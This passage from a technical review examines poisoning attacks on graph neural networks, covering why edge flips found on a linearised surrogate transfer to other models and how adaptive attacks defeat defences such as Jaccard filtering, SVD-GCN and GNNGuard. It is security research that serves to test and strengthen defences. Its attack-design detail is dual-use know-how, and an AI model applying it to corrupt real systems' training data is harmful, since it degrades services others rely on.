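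*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) re-evaluated Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges and found much smaller effects. On Cora, a GCN with ordinary word features still reached 74.6% accuracy, a relative drop of about 8% from its clean accuracy. With the same budget, Li, Liu and colleagues had measured 60.3% and Zhan and Pei 55.9%. Ma and colleagues used a larger GCN, with 256 hidden values, and a low learning rate, either of which could have contributed to the gap. Another possible cause is a mismatch between the labelled nodes used in the attack and those used to train the victim, given how much accuracy Zhan and Pei recovered by changing the training nodes. This is only a guess, since Ma and colleagues don't discuss the gap.

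In the same study, the relative loss for a GCN with word features was 14.0% on Pubmed, 11.6% on a citation network of papers from 2023 onwards, and 3.3% on a graph of Amazon products. Features from a language model usually made the victims more robust. With E5-Large, a text-embedding model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset, the GCN's relative loss fell to 4.5% on Cora and 9.0% on Pubmed. These features separate the classes better than word counts do, so a victim can rely more on a paper's own text and less on the paper's neighbours.

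## Why changes found on the surrogate should mislead another model

Metattack's flips damaged Column Networks and DeepWalk as well as GCNs, although the attack never used those models. The search itself does not guarantee this. Nettack and Metattack choose flips only for their effect on the surrogate, so the case for transfer depends on how much other models resemble it. The argument has three premises:

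1. The victim and the surrogate combine information from neighbours in a similar way.
2. They learn from the same graph and labels, so they rely on the same regularities, chiefly homophily.
3. Removing the ReLU loses little, and a simpler surrogate may even transfer better than a complex one.

If all three hold, a flip that lowers the surrogate's margin should usually lower the victim's too.

### How similar the averaging is

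An ordinary GCN can reproduce the surrogate exactly. Any number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so two hidden units per class are enough, one for positive values and one for negative values. Cora has seven classes, so this takes 14 hidden units, and the standard GCN has 16.

Training may not produce those weights, however. In the two-triangle example, suppose a GCN's only hidden unit responds to evidence for t's true class and ignores evidence against it. Adding the false edge t–x would lower t's score for that class from 1.000 to 0.696, while the surrogate's margin would fall to 0.552. The false edge would still do more damage than deleting t–a, which leaves 0.924 in both models, but less than the surrogate predicts.

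The best flip can also depend on how the victim combines neighbours. GIN adds up the neighbours' values without dividing by degree. With two rounds of plain addition and no learned network in between, t has a margin of 9 on the clean graph. Deleting t–a lowers this to 5, and adding t–x lowers it only to 6, so the deletion is the better first flip. On the surrogate, the same deletion has almost no effect. The four flips that Nettack chose earlier would still make the summing model misclassify t, with a margin of −5.

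GraphSAGE keeps a node's own values separate from its neighbours' values, and a false edge can't change a node's own features. Suppose each layer takes a weighted mean of a node's own value and the average of its neighbours' values. With a weight of 0.5 on the node's own value, Nettack's four flips give t a margin of −0.333. With a weight of 0.7, the margin is 0.040 and t keeps its class. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a single linear layer on a homophilous graph, where a harmful flip raises the attacker's loss less if the layer gives the node's own features more weight than plain averaging does. In the paper's tests on Cora, GraphSAGE still classified 37% of Nettack's targets correctly, compared with 18% for a GCN and 14% for GAT.

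Changes found on the surrogate can mislead GAT even though its weights depend on the features of both nodes, and it could therefore learn to give a dissimilar neighbour little weight. The weights in each neighbourhood are positive and add up to 1, so a false neighbour always has some influence. Training also provides few misleading links from which GAT could learn to discount them, since about 80% of Cora's edges join papers of the same class.

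DeepWalk resembles the surrogate least, since it uses no words and learns its vectors without labels. What they share is the random walk. Consider a walk that at each step either stays where it is or moves to a neighbour, all with equal probability, and let P be the matrix of these probabilities. Then

[Â²]_uv = √(d_u/d_v) · [P²]_uv

Each weight in the surrogate is thus the probability that a two-step walk from u ends at v, adjusted for the two nodes' degrees. After the attacker adds the edge t–x, a walk from t has a 1/16 chance of ending at y, and multiplying this by √(4/3) gives the weight of 0.072 calculated earlier. DeepWalk's walks are longer and never stay in place, but the false edge lets them cross between the triangles too. However, Nettack also chooses false neighbours for their words, which have no effect on DeepWalk.

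### What homophily implies for a linear model

The second premise is easiest to analyse for a linear model. Zhu, Jin and colleagues considered a graph with K classes in which each node's features mix a marker of its class with a uniform background. Every node near the target and the labelled nodes has d neighbours. A fraction h of these share its class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The model's scores are Ā²XW, where Ā takes the unweighted mean of a node and its neighbours instead of using the weights in Â. After training, the attacker adds or deletes one edge between the target and a correctly classified node with d_a neighbours.

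In this setting, some W gives every labelled node a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so the clean margin is 1. Zhu, Jin and colleagues then derived the change in the attack loss:

± (d+1)(K−1) · [ d_a(d(hK−1) + hK + K − 2) + (d+2)(K−1) ] / [ (d_a+1)² · (d(hK−1) + K − 1)² ]

The sign is positive if the attacker adds an edge to another class or deletes one within the class, and negative for the opposite changes. If h is at least 1/K, the value that randomly placed edges would give, all the other factors are positive, so a flip helps the attacker only if it makes the graph less homophilous. The researchers also proved that, under the same condition, changing the target's own edges raises the loss more than a change two steps away.

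The derivation assumes that a flip leaves the averaging weights unchanged. In the two-triangle example, the formula implies that adding t–x and deleting t–a each lower the margin by 0.444. If we recompute the means with the new degrees, the addition lowers the margin by 0.500 and the deletion doesn't lower it at all, because t still averages only over nodes of its own class. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

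The theorem supports transfer because it doesn't depend on the details of W. Adding edges to nodes of other classes is likely to harm any model that has learned to treat neighbours as evidence of a node's class. But not every edge between classes is an effective attack, as DICE's weak results show. Homophily can explain why the same kinds of edge flip harm both models, but not why one false neighbour is much more harmful than another.

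Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared the theorem with Nettack's choices when it could flip only one edge per target. Every flip in the effective attacks on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed reduced homophily, and all but one added an edge. This agrees better with the recomputed means than with the formula, which gives additions and deletions equal effects.

### When the graph is not homophilous

In a heterophilous graph, the harmful direction can depend on degrees. The theorem gives a threshold for the false neighbour's degree:

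d_a ≥ (d+2)(K−1) / (d−K+2)

Below this threshold, or if the target has at most K − 2 neighbours, only flips that increase heterophily help the attacker. Above it, flips that reduce heterophily can be the harmful ones if h is low enough. For example, the threshold is about 6.9 for a target with ten neighbours in a graph with five classes. If the false neighbour has 20 links, h must also be below 0.084. A victim that averages differently could have a different threshold, so the direction of a harmful flip is less certain to transfer.

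Nettack mostly avoided this complication by choosing false neighbours with only one or two links. The tests used FB100, a social network with two classes and nearly random mixing (h = 0.531), and Snap, a patent-citation graph with five classes and h = 0.134. All of Nettack's effective flips added edges between nodes that a GCN assigned to different classes, but only 50% of these edges on FB100 and 65% on Snap joined nodes whose true classes differed.

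In the other cases, the false neighbour belonged to the target's own class, but the GCN had misclassified it. These flips depend on the GCN's mistakes, and a victim that classifies the false neighbour correctly might gain useful evidence from the new edge. On the three homophilous graphs, every false neighbour was from another class, so the argument from shared regularities is much stronger for those graphs.

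Changes found on the surrogate can mislead the victim even if the two models don't learn from exactly the same data. *Blackknife* trains its surrogate on only the edges that touch the target nodes, the targets' true labels and the raw features of the nodes involved. It reports competitive attack success rates across five victim architectures on graphs with several types of node. Blackknife is an evasion attack. Having less information seems to hurt poisoning attacks more, since Metattack lost most of its effect on a GCN when it had access to only 30% of the nodes.

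### Gradient alignment and the case for simple surrogates

The best-known theory of transfer comes from other kinds of data. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces, but no graphs. Suppose that an attacker changes an input by a small distance ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient g_s. If g_v is the victim's gradient, the victim's loss rises by approximately

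ε · ‖g_v‖ · cos(g_s, g_v)

An attacker who knew the victim's gradient would achieve an effect of ε · ‖g_v‖. The cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and victim's gradients, called gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of that effect that transfers. A victim with a larger ‖g_v‖ is also easier to mislead with any surrogate.

Alignment is less informative about edge flips. Suppose there are only two possible changes, with gradients of 3 and 4 on the surrogate and 4 and 3 on the victim. The alignment is 24/25, or 0.96, so a small change in the surrogate's direction keeps 96% of the possible effect. But an attacker who can make only one change picks the second, which has 75% of the first's effect on the victim. With a small budget, whether the same few flips rank highest on both models matters more than how well their gradients align overall.

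The argument for a simple surrogate is that its loss should vary less with the training data. A complex model can fit its training data in many ways, so its loss may have narrow peaks that move when the data change. An attack that relies on such a peak may not work on another model. A smoother surrogate has fewer of these peaks, so its best changes are more likely to work on other models. Demontis and colleagues trained each surrogate on several samples of data and calculated the variance of its loss at the attacked points.

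The experiments compared weakly and strongly regularised versions of several kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and neural networks. In the digit experiment, the victim and the surrogate learned from separate sets of 5,900 images. Evasion attacks transferred better on average from the strongly regularised surrogates, even when the surrogate had only a fifth of its training images. The malware experiment, which had the same main findings, is closer to edge flipping because the attacker could only add whole features, up to 30 per app.

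For poisoning, by contrast, the best surrogates were generally those with a similar level of regularisation to the victim's, and good alignment mattered more than low variance. In the experiment with faces, strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly. Neural networks were also fairly resistant to poisoned digits made with strongly regularised linear surrogates, perhaps because they could fit the unusual examples without misclassifying others. This work therefore gives little reason to expect that a simpler surrogate is better for Metattack.

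Even for evasion, the result doesn't directly support removing a ReLU. Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Their experiments compare, for example, two logistic regressions with different penalties. The nearest equivalent for the linearised surrogate would be more weight decay or earlier stopping.

If the surrogate has a single matrix W and weight decay, linearity removes one source of variance, the dependence on starting weights. But that is variation between training runs on the same data, whereas Demontis and colleagues measured variation between samples of data. Variation between samples should matter less to a gray-box attacker, who has the victim's own graph and labels.

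Work on image classifiers gives some support for using surrogates that are not fully trained. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that attacks made on such surrogates transferred better than attacks made with earlier methods. Zügner and Günnemann found no such consistent benefit for Metattack when they cut its surrogate's training to 10 steps.

A surrogate's robustness also seems to be a poor predictor of how well attacks transfer from it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and picked one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. Across nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten surrogates, these results rule out a consistently strong relationship but not a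 modest one.

### Changing the surrogate and keeping the attack

Testing the third premise on graphs would require changing only the surrogate while keeping the attack, the data and the victims the same. Liu and colleagues came closest in their experiment on surrogate learning with isometric mapping (SRLIM). They used the attack procedure from EpoAtk, a variant of Metattack that generates, evaluates and recombines candidate flips, but trained the surrogate differently.

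SRLIM addresses the concern that a classifier learns to group nodes by class and loses other information about how close they are in the graph. Suppose a node is closest to class B in the graph, but training happens to place its hidden values next to those of class C. The gradient will then favour flips that push the node towards C, and another model may not have this weakness. SRLIM calculates the similarity of nodes from the shortest paths between them, and adds a penalty to the training loss if the similarities of their hidden values differ from these graph similarities. The surrogate is otherwise a two-layer GCN.

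The table shows the percentage of nodes that each victim misclassified when the attacker changed 5% of the edges. Each figure is a mean over 20 runs, excluding the highest and lowest. ChebNet is an older graph network with separate weights for a node's own features and for its surroundings.

| Victim | Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | none | 32.2 | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| GCN | EpoAtk | 39.4 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
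| GCN | SRLIM | 40.1 | 30.8 | 29.4 |
| ChebNet | none | 31.5 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| ChebNet | EpoAtk | 33.3 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| ChebNet | SRLIM | 33.9 | 25.1 | 19.6 |

The new surrogate raised the error by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the GCN and 0.4 for ChebNet across all three graphs and budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%. Liu and colleagues gave no standard deviations for these figures, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

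The victim's architecture mattered much more. With a 5% budget, SRLIM raised the GCN's error by an average of 10.5 points and ChebNet's by only 2.8. A better-trained surrogate closed little of that gap, which suggests that it is more important for the surrogate and victim to average in similar ways than how the surrogate learns. SRLIM adds a constraint rather than simplifying the model, so its success is not evidence for using a linear surrogate.

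No published test seems to switch only the surrogate's ReLU on or off. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) tests the reverse transfer, using a two-layer GCN as the surrogate and SGC as one of the victims. The attack's damage appears after the victim removes the influence of some of its training data. It harmed SGC about as much as it harmed another GCN, which suggests that the two models share many weaknesses, as the third premise requires. It harmed GAT even more, and GAT's accuracy on Cora fell to near random. But the experiment used only one surrogate, so it can't show whether an attack designed on SGC would have worked better or worse.

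Researchers have compared linear and nonlinear surrogates more directly for attackers who can query the victim. Such a surrogate learns from the victim's answers to predict how much each changed graph will raise the attack loss, rather than classifying nodes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), a linear model of this kind predicted the losses about as accurately as a nonlinear one on two of three datasets, while the nonlinear model was arguably better on the third, PROTEINS. The victims classified whole graphs, and the surrogate could learn from their outputs, so the result is only weak evidence about gray-box attacks on node classification.

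An attacker could also train an ensemble of surrogates and look for flips that raise their average loss. This should make the attack less dependent on one model's starting weights or architecture. But SRLIM's gains come from a single surrogate, so they don't show how much an ensemble would add, or whether including a linear model in it would help.

### Attacks without labels or a trained surrogate

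If much of the information needed for an attack lies in the graph itself, an attacker should be able to do some damage without training a classifier. *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack, called STACK. The attacker has no labels, can't query the victim, and doesn't know whether the victim is a graph neural network or a method based on random walks.

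STACK uses the fact that both kinds of model depend on closely related matrices. If A includes self-loops and D contains the degrees, these matrices have the form

S = D^(−α) A D^(α−1)

Setting α to ½ gives the GCN's propagation matrix, and setting it to 1 gives the probabilities of a random walk. The attacker looks for the flips that change S^k most, where k is the number of steps. Since the answer depends on α, the attacker instead maximises a lower bound on this change that uses only the eigenvalues of S, which are the same for every α. The attacker approximates how each flip would change the eigenvalues, to avoid recomputing them for every candidate.

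The STACK attack lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, by 5.5% in node classification and 29.5% in graph classification. It had no information about the nodes' classes, so it could not deliberately connect nodes of different classes. Its success shows that changing how information spreads through the graph can by itself reduce a model's performance.

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, used random walks to choose which nodes to attack. Their attacker adds the same small change to the features of each chosen node and leaves the edges alone. Under simplifying assumptions about the labels and the network, the expected rise in the total loss is proportional to

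I_i = Σ_j [M^L]_ji

where M contains the probabilities of a random walk and L is the number of layers. The score I_i is high if walks from many nodes tend to end at i. In the earlier citation example, the one-layer scores are 2.19 for r, 0.94 for p and 0.83 for q. Paper r scores highest because it has many neighbours, most of which have few other links.

Attacking the nodes with the highest scores raised the victim's loss a great deal but had much less effect on the number of misclassified nodes. Ma, Ding and Mei attribute this to diminishing returns. Once one attacked node has changed a prediction, attacking another that influences the same prediction adds to the loss but causes no new error. They added a greedy correction for this overlap, which significantly raised the misclassification rate. The graph alone can thus identify nodes that influence the victim's loss.

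Ngo and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a trained surrogate adds. Their baseline, L¹D-RND, picks false neighbours by degree and features, without a surrogate or gradients. With one edge change per target, it caused a GCN trained on the clean graph to misclassify 13.2% of cases on Cora and 15.2% on Citeseer, compared with 29.6% and 28.1% for Nettack. The simple rule was about half as effective as searching with a trained model.

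## Defended victims and attacks fitted to them

The edges that an attacker adds using the linearised surrogate tend to share patterns that a defender can use to remove them. The false edges usually join papers with few words in common, and they mainly change the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. Each pattern has led to defences that stop most of Nettack's attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can often choose edges that don't fit the pattern.

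### Filtering edges by shared words

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, looked at the edges that several attacks changed in Cora-ML. The attacks tended to add edges rather than delete them, and mostly linked the target to nodes with different words and labels. In one case, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours by deleting its edge to a fairly similar node and adding edges to two nodes that shared no words with it. This fits the way the surrogate scores edge flips, since a paper whose words point strongly to another class is unlikely to share many words with the target.

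The researchers measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two papers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Their defence, Jaccard filtering, works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of the two ends of every edge in the graph, which an attacker may have changed.
2. Delete every edge with a similarity at or below a threshold, which was zero in the original tests.
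3. Train an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

After Nettack's attacks, a retrained GCN correctly classified 2.5% of the 40 targets on each of Cora-ML and Citeseer. With the filter, it correctly classified 60% on Cora-ML and 77.5% on Citeseer. The filter barely affected accuracy on the clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, Jin and colleagues measured a GCN's accuracy as 38.4% without the filter and 64.6% with it.

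*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) repeats a similar check inside the network, at every layer. It measures the cosine similarity between the current representations of the two nodes each edge joins. The defence gives more weight to edges between similar nodes and removes edges between very dissimilar ones. Each layer also keeps part of the previous layer's edge weights, which makes training more stable.

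In a direct Nettack attack on Cora, with a budget equal to the target's degree, a GCN classified 25.0% of targets correctly. Accuracy rose to 52.5% with Jaccard filtering and 70.5% with GNNGuard. On Citeseer, GNNGuard raised accuracy from 17.5% to 72.0%. Zhang and Zitnik say this roughly restores performance to its level before the attack, which they give as 82.6% on Cora and 72.1% on Citeseer. But they chose only targets that the model had classified correctly, so the fair baseline is probably 100%.

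### Keeping only the large singular values

In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues compared the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after Nettack's attacks. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, and each pattern's singular value measures its strength. The strongest patterns usually describe structure that involves many edges, such as dense groups and well-connected nodes. Nettack changed the small singular values but hardly changed the large ones.

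The defence keeps only the strongest patterns:

1. Decompose the attacked adjacency matrix as A = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, with the singular values σ_i in decreasing order.
2. Keep the first r terms and add them up again. The researchers tried 5, 10, 15 and 50 terms, and 10 worked best.
3. Do the same with the feature matrix X.
4. Train a GCN on the two reconstructed matrices.

The table shows the percentage of targets that the GCN classified correctly.

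| Model and attack | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| GCN, Nettack | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Low-rank defence, no attack | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| Low-rank defence, Nettack | 64 | 59 | 62 |

Entezari and colleagues explained this by the size of the attack. If an attacker flips n of the target's edges, the largest singular value of the change is √n. With Nettack's usual budget, this value is √(d + 2) for a target with d neighbours. They argued that the defence discards the change if this value is smaller than the graph's tenth singular value. They estimated that fewer than 0.4% of nodes have enough neighbours for an attack to exceed this limit.

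Size can't be the whole explanation, because the target's d genuine edges form a pattern with a singular value of only √d. A false edge can also survive by blending into a strong pattern. Suppose t and x belong to separate, fully connected groups of ten nodes, and the defender keeps two singular values. After the attacker adds the edge t–x, the defence reduces its weight from 1 to 0.17 but also connects t to each of x's nine neighbours with a weight of 0.08. The total weight of t's links to the wrong group therefore falls only to 0.91. On the surrogate, t's margin is 0.841 with the defence and 0.854 without it, so the defence makes the attack slightly more effective.

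Entezari and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. Their attack, LowBlow, takes the change that Nettack makes and replaces some of its strongest patterns with those of the clean graph. The defended GCN then classified only 31% to 38% of targets correctly. However, LowBlow failed Nettack's degree test, and when the researchers allowed only edges that passed the test, the changes again affected mainly the small singular values. They concluded that this must be true of any unnoticeable attack. But they tested only modified Nettack attacks, and it might not be true of other sets of edges that pass the test.

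### When a defence stops a transferred attack

The surrogate lacks the victim's filter, so an attacker who relies on it may use the whole budget on edges that the victim will delete. If the attack then fails, the victim may be robust, or the attacker may have chosen the wrong edges.

In the two-triangle example, suppose that w shares one uninformative word with t, and that x and y share none. Nettack's four flips add t–x and t–y and delete t–a and t–b. Jaccard filtering removes both false edges, which leaves t with only its self-loop and a margin of 1.000, the same as before the attack. An attacker who knows about the filter would instead use three flips, adding t–w and deleting t–a and t–b. The filter keeps t–w, and the margin falls to −0.094, so the attack succeeds despite the defence.

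In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the flips against the defended victim itself rather than a generic surrogate. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that almost nobody used such attacks in research on graphs, although they were already standard in research on image classifiers. Researchers had often found a property of the edges made by a single attack, such as Nettack, and built a defence around it. They then tested the defence with edges transferred from Nettack or Metattack, both of which use the linearised surrogate.

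### Fitting attacks to seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven before running any experiments, usually choosing the most cited in a category. They left out adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked graphs, partly because a poisoning attack on it would take a great deal of computation. The table shows how each defence works and the main way they fitted their attacks to it.

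| Defence | How it works | How the attack changes |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filtering | deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | considers only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | keeps the large singular values | favours edges that survive the truncation |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaner graph along with the weights | uses several models with different random seeds |
| GRAND | randomly drops nodes' features and trains for consistent predictions | uses less randomness and starts from edges that harm ProGNN |
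| GNNGuard | weights edges by similarity in every layer | stops the similarity threshold from blocking gradients |
| RGCN | represents hidden values as distributions and gives uncertain ones less weight | follows gradients through the defended model |
| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the neighbourhood average with a softened median | computes gradients for absent edges too, and starts from edges that harm other models |

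Several of these changes deal with defences that hide useful gradients. For example, a hard threshold gives a zero gradient to an edge just below it, even if a small change would let the edge through. The attacker can search with a smoother copy of the defence and then test the resulting edges on the original, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did.

SVD-GCN needed more work because the gradients of a singular value decomposition are unstable. The researchers noticed that the strongest patterns in real graphs usually involve only a few prominent nodes. They therefore gave each possible edge between nodes i and j a weight

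W_ij = ½ (P_ii + P_jj), where P = Σ_{k≤r} v_k v_kᵀ

Here v_k is the k-th leading eigenvector of the clean adjacency matrix, and P_ii approximates how much of a change involving node i remains after the truncation. Multiplying the attacker's changes by the weights W_ij gives usable gradients. Nettack can also use the weights, by adding ln W_ij to each flip's score. The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, and the one on Jaccard filtering took half an hour.

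### How much robustness remained

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran each attack on five splits of Cora-ML and Citeseer. They tuned the defences and an undefended GCN to resist adaptive attacks, so that poor settings would not make a defence look weak. They kept the result of the strongest attack at each budget and measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, since below that level a defender would do better to discard the graph.

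Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary or linearised GCN. This is a relative reduction in the area, not a 40-point drop in accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in certain settings. SVD-GCN failed completely, and its accuracy fell to 24% when attacks on the whole of Cora-ML changed 2.5% of the edges and to 9% when they changed 5%.

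The successful attacks often lacked the regularities that the defences relied on. Edges that harmed SVD-GCN connected nodes of very high degree and changed the large singular values more than attacks on a GCN did. Edges that harmed GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, and the attacks on GNNGuard also used more deletions. With Jaccard filtering, the attacker had to choose nodes with some words in common, but the share of edges between different classes was about the same as in attacks on an undefended GCN. Papers from different classes often share a word or two, so the filter doesn't force the attacker to give up harmful edges.

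Even an undefended GCN was vulnerable to changes in the large singular values. The pattern that Entezari and colleagues found therefore seems to come from how Nettack chooses edges, and an effective attack doesn't need to follow it.

These attacks had a budget but no degree test. Mujkanovic and colleagues justified this partly on the grounds that the test had barely weakened Metattack. But that result came from undefended models, and the attack on SVD-GCN depends on adding edges to well-connected nodes. LowBlow affected the same kind of node and failed the test, so it would be worth checking how much the test would weaken the attack on SVD-GCN.

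### Wrong weights or the wrong formula

A surrogate attack can fail against a defended victim because the surrogate's W differs from what the victim has learned, or because softmax(Â²XW) leaves out the defence. In tests on single nodes that help to separate these explanations, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran Nettack both with its usual surrogate weights and with weights taken from the defended model. The defended model's weights rarely made the attack stronger, and many defences still stopped it. When they changed Nettack's search to account for the defence, for example by excluding edges that Jaccard filtering would delete, the attack became much stronger.

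The formula therefore seems to matter more than the weights. This helps an attacker who can't see the victim's weights, since correcting the formula requires only knowing or guessing the defence. However, the comparison may understate the benefit of knowing the weights, because most of these victims have a nonlinearity between their weight matrices, and weights trained that way may not suit a linear formula.

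Another attack in the same tests used no surrogate. It tried every flip near the target on the defended model, kept the most harmful one, and repeated this until the model misclassified the target. It often needed the fewest flips of any attack, although several attacks tied on most targets.

### Attackers who don't know the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues gave the attacker the defended model, its weights and all the data. A real attacker is unlikely to have all of this, so they acknowledge that transferred attacks also matter for security. Ngo and colleagues designed their benchmark for the case in which neither attacker nor defender knows the other's model or strategy, and they left out attacks made to circumvent a particular defence. GNNGuard was the strongest defence on homophilous graphs in that setting. Results like this estimate the risk from attackers who use standard tools and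 don't anticipate the defence, and these may be most of the attackers a system faces.

Some defences gain little from being kept secret. Jaccard filtering depends only on the edges and words, which a gray-box attacker has. The attacker needs to guess only that the victim uses a filter, and can avoid adding edges between papers with no words in common. If the victim has no filter, this precaution may weaken the attack only slightly, because many other harmful edges remain available.

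Ngo and colleagues also ran PRBCD on a fixed surrogate and directly on the defended victims, and the results differed only slightly. This seems to conflict with the 40% reduction, but Mujkanovic and colleagues did more than run a standard gradient attack on a defended model. They also repaired gradients, changed the loss and tried several starting points. Without such changes, an attack described as adaptive can still miss the defence's weaknesses.

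A defence can also stop attacks by discarding the graph's structure. On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded. A defence also needs to be accurate on the clean graph, which a low attack success rate doesn't show.

### Adaptive tests since 2025

Other researchers can use the collection of changed graphs from Mujkanovic and colleagues' adaptive attacks as a quick test. Edges fitted to one defence often harm others too, and those fitted to ProGNN transferred especially well. *GPromptShield* (2026), which defends a method of adapting pretrained graph models to new tasks, uses this collection of about 2,700 graphs and calls it a minimum standard. The collection is a harder test than Metattack alone, but it doesn't replace an attack on the new defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that SVD-GCN would partly pass the test without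 the graphs made to attack it.

*RGDM* tests its own defence against an attacker who knows about it. In the adaptive test, Metattack changes the graph produced by the defence instead of the original graph, with a budget of 25%. On Citeseer, adding RGDM made SG-GSR, an existing defence, 3.9% more accurate. A second test lets the attacker follow gradients through the step that selects edges. The paper limits its conclusion to these attacks at this budget and doesn't claim robustness to every attacker with full knowledge.

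Other recent defences still choose edges by a measurable property. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) estimates how well each edge withstands perturbation and removes the fragile ones, aiming to discard false edges while keeping useful structure. An attacker who knew the scoring rule could look for harmful edges with good scores, so the defence needs the same kind of adaptive test as a similarity filter.

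Defences did worse in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026), which studies large graph models that convert different graphs into a common representation. The paper tests four defences of this conversion step, including a low-rank one, and none withstands an adaptive attacker. Standardising the representation works best against a fixed attack, but an attacker who computes gradients through the standardisation recovers the attack's full effect. Another change, meant to protect one part of a model, led the attacker to target a different part and made the attack more successful than it was with no defence.

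Detecting attacks worked better than correcting for them. On the GFT model, a detector had an AUC of about 0.87 even against an attacker who tried to evade it, meaning that it rated an attacked example as more suspicious than a clean one about 87% of the time. On the GraphAny model, the attacker could bring the detector close to chance, but doing so reduced the attack's success rate from 37% to 12%.

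Adaptive tests can also overestimate robustness. The gradient-free search of Akhondzadeh and colleagues may find edges that these tests miss, because it doesn't need the gradient that a hard threshold blocks. Every attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and a better search can lower that bound. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no set of changes within a given budget can alter the prediction.

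If flips found with softmax(Â²XW) stay within the budget and make a defended victim misclassify a node, the victim is vulnerable, even if the surrogate barely resembles it. A failed surrogate attack does not prove that the victim is robust.
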